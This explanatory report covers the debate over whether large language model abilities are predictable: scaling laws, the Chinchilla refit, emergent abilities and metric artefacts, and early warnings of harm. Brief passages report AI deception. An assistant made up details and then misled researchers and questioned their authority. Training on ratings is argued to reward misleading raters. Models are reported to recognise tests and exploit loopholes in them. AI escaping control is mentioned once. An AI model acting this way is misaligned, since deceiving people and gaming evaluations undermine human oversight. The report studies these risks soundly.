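# Are the abilities and social effects of large language models unpredictable? Warnings, evidence and counterarguments

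## What would it mean for a language model to be unpredictable?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as the start of a sentence, a question or half-written software, and produces text likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A single model can translate, write code and summarise a contract, although nobody programmed each of those skills separately. Since about 2021, people have argued over how well anyone can predict what the next model will do.

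Some observers warn that new models bring abilities their makers did not expect, and that companies release them to huge numbers of people anyway. Others reply that progress follows measurable trends, so nobody who watches them should be surprised by the effects. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they are often talking about different things. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that the models' average error at predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as they grow, but their specific abilities remain hard to foresee.

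### How developers train a model

A large language model starts as a mathematical function with billions of parameters, which are numbers initially set at random. Developers feed in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which way to adjust each parameter so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Programmers never enter facts such as that apples grow on trees. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in its explainer that a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed".

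Training reduces a number called the loss. For each token in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss for the whole text is the average of these values. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at a probability of one in ten, the loss would be 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The two numbers carry the same information, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats them as one measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

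The compute needed to train a language model depends mostly on two choices, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, when the algorithm computes how to adjust the parameters. The total compute is therefore close to 6 × N × D.

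This stage, known as pretraining, produces a text predictor that is not yet a useful assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training rewards the ones that score well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. He adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

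Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out whatever later stages of training add to a model's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained after pretraining, using reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in written steps before answering. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many test scores, and its top score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. It is uncertain how much of the speed-up is due to reasoning models, because Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, some months before they came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide.

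### The scaling law, and what ten times the compute buys

Loss is the part of the story where prediction works best. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The most widely used version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at Google's laboratory DeepMind:

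L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Earlier text does not fully determine what comes next, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong, and no amount of compute can bring the loss below E. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the data grows. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink.

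Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the five constants to the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, then raises the compute tenfold in two ways. The equal split multiplies both model size and data by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The other split, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020, puts most of the extra compute into a bigger model.

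| | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the compute, equal split | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| Ten times the compute, 2020 split | 385 billion | 2.5 trillion | 0.047 | 0.138 | 1.875 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss from about 1.94 to about 1.86, which is less than 4%, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5. The part of the loss above the floor, which training can still remove, falls by 29%. But nobody can tell from the formula whether that drop is the difference between a model that fails at long division and one that gets it right.

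The constants, which are often quoted, turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded them too coarsely and because their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

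With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's calculated loss is 1.97 instead of 1.94, and ten times the compute lowers it by 0.05 instead of 0.07. These changes are small near the data, but the estimated floor rises more, from 1.69 to 1.82, and the floor is what matters for how far scaling can go.

### Bigger models or more text?

The two rows of the table with ten times the compute differ by only 0.01, but the disagreement behind them mattered. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger when compute rises tenfold. Laboratories followed this advice and trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and data should grow at the same rate, which in practice means about 20 tokens for every parameter.

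DeepMind tested this directly against its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Under the published formula, the better split between model size and text alone gave nearly four-fifths of the improvement expected from a tenfold increase in compute, or about half under the corrected formula.

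Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of small models, many with under 100 million parameters. They also blamed its training schedule, which had the same length for every run and so made short runs look worse than they needed to. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap to how the 2020 team counted parameters. That team had left out the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but hardly any of a large one.

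Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now deliberately use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run once millions of people are using it. To apply a scaling law, a forecaster therefore has to know both how much money a company has and how it will choose to spend it.

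### Why laws fitted on small models fail

Scaling laws are attractive because they should let researchers extrapolate from small, cheap experiments to large, expensive ones. In practice, researchers have often drawn wrong conclusions from small experiments, and many came to believe that scaling laws only show up in large models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, report a more mundane explanation in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Researchers can miss a scaling law by trying too few combinations of the settings chosen before training, such as how much to change the parameters at each step (the learning rate) and how much text to process at a time. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size, and checked it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations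 of settings per size, they saw no law. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clearly visible but the estimate was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need more searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. If a researcher tries four combinations, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. Poor tuning can therefore make a small model seem worse than it is, which distorts or hides the trend across model sizes. Searching more settings for small models takes relatively little compute, since one run at a billion parameters uses about as much as 65,000 runs at 4 million.

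This finding is in slight tension with the bookkeeping explanation of the earlier dispute. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. The two results are compatible, since laws based on different ways of counting can all predict loss well and still give different advice on how to split a budget. Both suggest that a failed scaling law is weaker evidence of real unpredictability than it looks, because the experiment may be at fault.

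Even with good tuning, long-range extrapolation is unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs at each model size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, and estimates of the floor varied widely. Their laws held across roughly one order of magnitude in model size, beyond which small errors compound.

### A law without dates

The formula gives the loss for a certain amount of compute and data, but it does not predict when anyone will use that much, or whether somebody will find a better training method first.

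A recent case shows the difference. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because loss depends on the text and code is easier to predict than most prose. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still brings improvements. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

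Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong, but that does not show that the scaling law was wrong. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offered a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. The commenter did not claim to know this, but considered it the default explanation. If it is right, the jump came from the company's schedule, and a forecaster who knew the compute and the methods might have predicted it.

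### Three questions behind one word

All of this concerns loss, which few people outside a laboratory care about. When people call language models unpredictable, they usually mean one of three other things.

Before training a larger model, people can try to predict its test scores from the results of smaller models. Average performance tends to improve as loss falls. Single abilities are harder to predict, and researchers dispute whether some of them really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how the tests are scored. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference to weather forecasting, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than the weather on any one day.

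It can be hard to predict what a released model will turn out to do. Developers can test it as much as they like, but nobody can try every input. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick that made models much better at mathematics with no further training. Tests can also show that an ability is present but can't prove that one is absent. Even a developer that correctly forecast every benchmark score could still learn from customers that its model does things it hadn't expected.

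The effects of a model's wide use on society depend on prices, employers, laws, and what people decide to do with it, so a test score is little help in predicting them. Even narrow questions about these effects take a long time to answer. According to CSET, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it took almost a year to prepare and run a trial of whether such models helped people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams spend hundreds of hours on plans with and without a model, and found no sign that the models of the time helped.

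Being able to answer one of these questions does not mean being able to answer the others. A laboratory might correctly predict next year's benchmark scores, for example, without knowing how cheap machine translation will affect translators' pay.

In this report, a change is "disruptive" if it is faster than, or different in kind from, what the people affected had prepared for. Disruption therefore depends on preparation as well as technology. A change that specialists forecast years ahead can still disrupt a school that never heard the forecast or had no money to act on it.

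Almost anything can look obvious or unforeseeable in hindsight, so claims that language models are predictable or unpredictable need the same test: whether anyone made a forecast beforehand, how specific it was, and what happened. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score on the MMLU benchmark would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, so the forecast was specific but greatly underestimated the pace of progress. OpenAI, according to overfeed.news, expects "further transformative capabilities" once its loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The loss is precise enough to check, but without some agreement now on what would count as transformative, it will be hard to say later that the forecast about capabilities failed.

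## Who warned that language models are unpredictable, and on what evidence?

The fullest early warning came from people who were building the models. Ganguli and colleagues worked at Anthropic, and several of them had earlier helped to create GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020 that started much of this debate. In 2022 they made four claims:

- Overall performance improves smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute.
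- A specific ability can nevertheless appear abruptly once models reach a certain size.
- People can type in anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it.
- Outputs are open-ended as well. Even for a fixed question, nobody can say in advance what a model will write.

The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

### How smooth progress can hide a jump

Ganguli and colleagues used film recommendations to test the claim about smooth progress. Each model read a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 of their past film ratings, then predicted how that person would rate another film on a scale of one to five. None of the models had special training for this task.

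The typical error fell smoothly as the models grew, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. Random guessing gives an error of 1.91, predicting each film's average rating gives 0.98, and the best specialised system at the time reached 0.82. The team extended the trend and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, over 4,500 times the size of GPT-3. A company could have learned from a few cheap experiments that using a language model to predict film ratings was a bad investment.

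A model can improve smoothly overall while gaining particular abilities abruptly, because any one task is a tiny part of what it predicts. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among a thousand possible answers (a loss of 6.9 on that token) to getting every sum right (a loss of zero). Its average loss falls by about 0.000007. Ten times the compute lowers the average by 0.05 to 0.07, so nobody watching the loss would notice that the model had learned to add.

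This shows only that jumps are possible. To show that they happen, Ganguli and colleagues collected three examples from other teams' results:

- **Addition.** GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.
- **Exam questions.** On MMLU, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, when guessing gets 25%. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.
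- **Programming.** Google tested models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% between a model of 68 billion parameters and one of 138 billion, after barely rising while model size grew a hundredfold.

The two most dramatic examples have the widest gaps between models. GPT-3's largest version was 13 times the size of the next one down, and the models in the Gopher comparison differ in size by a factor of more than 45. With so few points, it is hard to tell whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved steadily between those sizes. The models in the programming example are much closer in size, but the jump there is only a drop in the failure rate from 94% to 87%. Other researchers later argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many such jumps.

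Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their anecdotal experience, abrupt jumps happened in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They did not know what caused the jumps or whether any signs preceded them.

### Abilities nobody had looked for

The evidence on open-ended inputs comes from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further on fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to offer only fantasy role-playing gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

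For a more careful demonstration, Ganguli and colleagues chose the task of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, which they thought no language model should do. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used the same records in 2016 to show that COMPAS, a program that gives courts a risk score for each defendant, was inaccurate and racially biased.

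The researchers gave the model each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They put 50 solved examples before each question, then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They ran the experiment twice, once with the defendant's race in the prompt and once without it.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.5 times as often as white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times as often when the prompt included it. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. In absolute terms the model made fewer of these mistakes than COMPAS. With race in the prompt, it wrongly flagged 30% of Black and 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend, against 45% and 24% for COMPAS.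 (30 divided by 12.6 is about 2.4, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and the bias ratio climbed smoothly from about 12 billion parameters upwards. Anyone who had run the test on a series of smaller models could have seen both trends, but nobody had thought to run it. The researchers partly taught the model the task through the 50 solved examples, which they suspected were the source of some of the bias. They also warned that such records contain errors and provide little evidence of how a tool would work in a real court.

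Toxicity followed the same pattern. The team took 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), and had models of several sizes continue each snippet 25 times. An automatic detector scored the continuations. Larger models wrote more toxic text, and the increase was smooth. The Gopher team had found a very similar trend. It's unclear how much of the difference a human reader would notice. Such detectors can also be biased against text about minority groups.

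Nobody can forecast the individual answer in this case. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and made up several of the details. When they asked if it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority.

The addition, exam and programming results are jumps, or at least look like jumps, while the recidivism and toxicity results are smooth trends that someone had to look for. Testing smaller models gives no warning of an ability that really jumps, but it works well for one that rises smoothly, provided someone thinks of the right test. Much of the harm in the paper is of the smooth kind, which is more manageable.

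### Why companies release models they cannot fully predict

Ganguli and colleagues also argued that the predictable part makes the unpredictable part more dangerous. Because of scaling laws, a company can calculate what a given reduction in loss will cost. Lower loss tends to mean better performance across many uses, so the company can expect a return without knowing which search queries or programming tasks will improve. That makes a large training run easier to justify than most research, where both the cost and the result are uncertain. The company then builds the model and has a strong incentive to release it. But the details that determine whether the model does harm, such as what it can do and what users will ask of it, become clear only afterwards.

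Besides money, they listed scientific usefulness and prestige, which helps with hiring and sales, as motives for developing large models. They expected these motives to outweigh the obstacles, which were the cost of training (several million dollars for GPT-3), the shortage of skilled engineers, unsolved safety problems, and the lack of any agreed standard for a safe release.

They had some evidence for this. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, the United States and Britain announced a burst of models of similar size or larger. Meanwhile, the largest models that anyone could download for free had between 6 and 20 billion parameters. The compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and universities' share of those experiments had fallen sharply. Academics might have been good at finding hidden abilities,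 but they could study the largest models only through interfaces that the companies controlled.

They correctly predicted that more and more companies would build ever-larger models and have strong reasons to release them. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

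The argument is weakest where it infers financial returns from a model's loss. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Scaling laws predict technical measures, and customers may not pay more for a lower loss. The film experiment was an early sign of this, since a perfectly smooth trend led to a useless product. But the argument only requires companies and investors to believe that returns are predictable, and Bengio and colleagues report that many treat scaling laws as a guide for major investments.

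Anthropic sells language models, so its warning deserves some scrutiny. A company that calls its own kind of product unpredictable is admitting to a serious flaw, which makes the warning more believable. But the company is also telling people that the product is powerful, and Ganguli and colleagues themselves named prestige as a reason to publicise large models.

### Emergence, and everyone building on the same model

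Several of these ideas had appeared the year before in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The group of over 100 people at Stanford University summed up the importance of these models with the words "emergence" and "homogenization".

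Bommasani and colleagues used "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour comes out of training rather than being explicitly built. Their main example was in-context learning in GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a description in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. They wrote that nobody had trained for this ability or anticipated it.

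This claim is weaker than it sounds because, as CSET points out, every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, whether or not it appears suddenly.

Homogenization means that many products come to depend on the same few models. By 2021, developers were adapting almost every leading language system from one of a handful of models, such as Google's BERT, which Google also used in its search engine, with 4 billion users. Everyone who builds on such a model benefits from its improvements and inherits its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues thought the combination especially risky because nobody fully knows what the flaws are. They added that the effects of a particular product on particular users are easier to think through than those of a model that others may adapt to unforeseen uses.

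Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with both themes but thought the Stanford group had not taken them far enough. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, his short response from 2021, used a stricter meaning of emergence, in which a change in quantity produces a change in kind, as when ice warms gradually and then melts. One of its examples was GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared after a 30-fold increase in model size.

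Steinhardt also worried that institutions might respond too slowly. Judging by the examples so far, a new ability took between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. Homogenization makes this worse, since it is hard to replace a model once much of society's infrastructure relies on it.

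Steinhardt warned about two abilities, hacking and deception. Training models on human ratings would encourage deception, Steinhardt argued, because a model can earn a better score by misleading the rater. Neither prediction included a date or a number, so they can't be scored properly, but both were right about the direction. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

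Steinhardt anticipated two new abilities years ahead, which counts slightly against the claim that such abilities come without warning. He called for more forecasting because he did not think the future was unknowable.

The agreement between these authors is also less impressive than it looks, because they relied heavily on one model, GPT-3. Steinhardt, like Ganguli and colleagues, cited its arithmetic, and Bommasani and colleagues cited its in-context learning. Even the in-context learning example is debatable, because Steinhardt traced the first hint of learning from a few examples to work published in 2018, two years before GPT-3. The ability may have surprised mainly people who had missed that hint.

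### Harms that people foresaw without any sudden abilities

Other critics warned of harms that don't depend on sudden abilities. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traced the harms of language models to biased training data, datasets too large for anyone to check, the cost of training, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described how training data was skewed. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI then filtered much of GPT-3's data by picking pages that resembled GPT-2's. Another large dataset was cleaned by removing every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages written by and for gay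 and transgender people. A model trained on such text will reproduce its slant, and this is predictable without a theory of emergence.

Bender and colleagues did see a limit to what developers can foresee. A team can build up what they called documentation debt, when its dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Testing the finished model doesn't solve this, because the automatic detectors are unreliable and auditors have to know in advance which groups to check for. Ganguli and colleagues made the similar point that an ability stays hidden until someone asks for it.

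They also claimed that language models do not understand language at all and succeed on tests by manipulating its form. This claim has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. The claim is no longer much use for predicting what models will fail at, though philosophers can still argue about what counts as understanding. The warnings about bias and misplaced trust don't depend on this claim.

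Critics who worked inside a company could lose their jobs. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021). Gebru had refused to take her name off it, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) contains the most systematic list of risks. It describes 21 risks in six areas, gives a mechanism for each area, and marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated".

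| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | Stereotypes about social groups |
| Information hazards | The model gives out private or dangerous information that is in the data, or that it can infer | Leaks of personal data |
| Misinformation | The model gives a high probability to false statements | Bad medical or legal advice |
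| Malicious use | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | Personalised scams, code for cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction | Users put too much trust in a program that talks like a person | Users reveal private information |
| Automation, access and environment | Widely used products benefit some groups much more than others | Worse jobs, less work for artists |

The list is useful because it explains how the harms arise as well as naming them. For example, if discrimination and toxicity come from accurately imitating toxic text, then a model that imitates text better should, if nothing else changes, be more toxic. Weidinger and colleagues made this point, noting that models can do well by the standard of their training and badly by social standards. Ganguli and colleagues' toxicity result was therefore unsurprising to anyone who had followed this reasoning.

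Much of the list has since come true in some form. Bengio and colleagues document AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks, fabricated information, "companion" apps with tens of millions of users, and signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. However, Weidinger and colleagues gave no probabilities, dates or sizes for the 21 possible harms they listed, so the list could hardly turn out wrong, and a government in 2021 couldn't have used it to decide which harms to prepare for first.

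They also deliberately left out any risk that would need abilities several big steps beyond the models of the time. That limit made sense for a list built on known mechanisms, but it excluded the cases where sudden abilities would matter most. The 2026 review has a section on AI systems escaping human control, a risk with no counterpart among the 21.

### The view from public bodies in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared official view. World leaders asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated experts to advise on it. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

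Bengio and colleagues are cautious about sudden abilities, writing that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. Their example is again addition, but the jump came from asking models to work step by step. That was a discovery about how to use a model, and it would have surprised people even if abilities grew smoothly with size.

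They put more weight on what they call the evaluation gap, meaning that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

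Two older arguments also reappear, now applied to a much larger industry. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Ganguli and colleagues made a similar argument about incentives. And because products in healthcare, finance and education now depend on a small number of models, a fault in one model can affect all three fields at once, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned.

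Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for solid evidence may act only after the damage is done. This dilemma would exist even if every ability improved smoothly, because collecting evidence about social effects takes time.

The table compares what each group thought was hard to predict, and what it had at stake.

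| Who | What is hard to predict | Main evidence | Stake in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Specific abilities, inputs and outputs | Three jumps from other teams' results, plus their own experiments | Work for a company that sells such models |
| Steinhardt | When new kinds of behaviour will appear | GPT-3's arithmetic, comparisons with physics | Researches AI safety and forecasting |
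| Bommasani and colleagues | Abilities and flaws that many products inherit | GPT-3's in-context learning, wide use of BERT | Belong to a Stanford centre that studies these models |
| Bender and colleagues | What is in the training data | Studies of web data and biased outputs | Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Little, for the harms they chose to cover | Known mechanisms and observed cases | Mostly employees of DeepMind |
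| Bengio and colleagues | Some new abilities, and behaviour after release | Review of research up to late 2025 | Independent writers with a mandate from governments |

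## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly, one of them GPT-3's three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens more. It called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, and most later researchers have used this definition. On a chart of scores against model size, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it, so extending the flat part would not have predicted the rise.

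Wei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, searched published results for charts with this shape and trained no new models. Their largest source was BIG-Bench, which *Beyond the Imitation Game* describes as a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Two of the co-authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks and agreed on which ones to call emergent. They judged by eye because any rule for what counts as "near random" would also have been subjective.

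Performance improved smoothly on nearly 60 tasks and jumped on 25 with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA. On others, it jumped only with PaLM, a larger Google model, or stayed at chance for every model. Forty tasks fitted no category, for instance because the test had too few questions. Arithmetic was the most famous example of emergence, but performance jumped relatively rarely on arithmetic tasks and improved smoothly on several simple ones.

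Two of the cases show how much the sizes varied:

- **Three-digit addition and subtraction.** The jump began with the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train.
- **Word in Context.** This test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla. PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a hundred times the compute of the addition case.

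The second case also involved a mistaken diagnosis. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might explain its poor result, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded without that change.

The size at which an ability appears depends on the model. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored close to chance. They suspected that PaLM did better because of better training data and some differences in design.

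### How smooth progress turns into a jump

The main challenge came a year later from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford University. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had already noticed that BIG-Bench tasks with abrupt improvement often involved several steps or "brittle metrics". Schaeffer and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation and tested it.

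Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so a bigger model has a lower loss. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, the probability p of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This also changes smoothly with N. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long, and that the test gives a point only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

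chance of a fully right answer = p^k

expected number of wrong tokens = k × (1 − p)

Mistakes are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the approximation is good enough to reproduce the shape of the published charts. For a five-token answer it gives these values:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
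|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average from a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while the second adds 42.

Small tests make this worse. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 fully right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and look as if it can't do the task at all. Wide gaps between model sizes also make a steep curve look like a step.

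Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. The usual score gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 40% gets nothing if a wrong option is at 45%. It then gets full credit when a small further increase puts the right option ahead.

### Testing the idea on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tried this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, that anyone could query through OpenAI. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers as right or wrong, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits.

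They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. Under this score, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under the right-or-wrong score. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^k predicts.

This reanalysis is weaker than it looks. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, pointed out that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also objected that the chart with more test questions uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The largest GPT-3 model was 26 times the size of the next one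 tested, so four data points cannot establish whether progress between them was smooth or sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted jumps in results from BIG-Bench, which cover far more tasks and use 39 preferred metrics (ways of scoring). Using an automatic measure of how abruptly scores rise, they found possible jumps under at most five of the metrics. Using Jason Wei's hand-made labels, they found jumps under only four, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for over 92% of those jumps. If models really gained abilities suddenly, jumps should have appeared under other reasonable metrics too.

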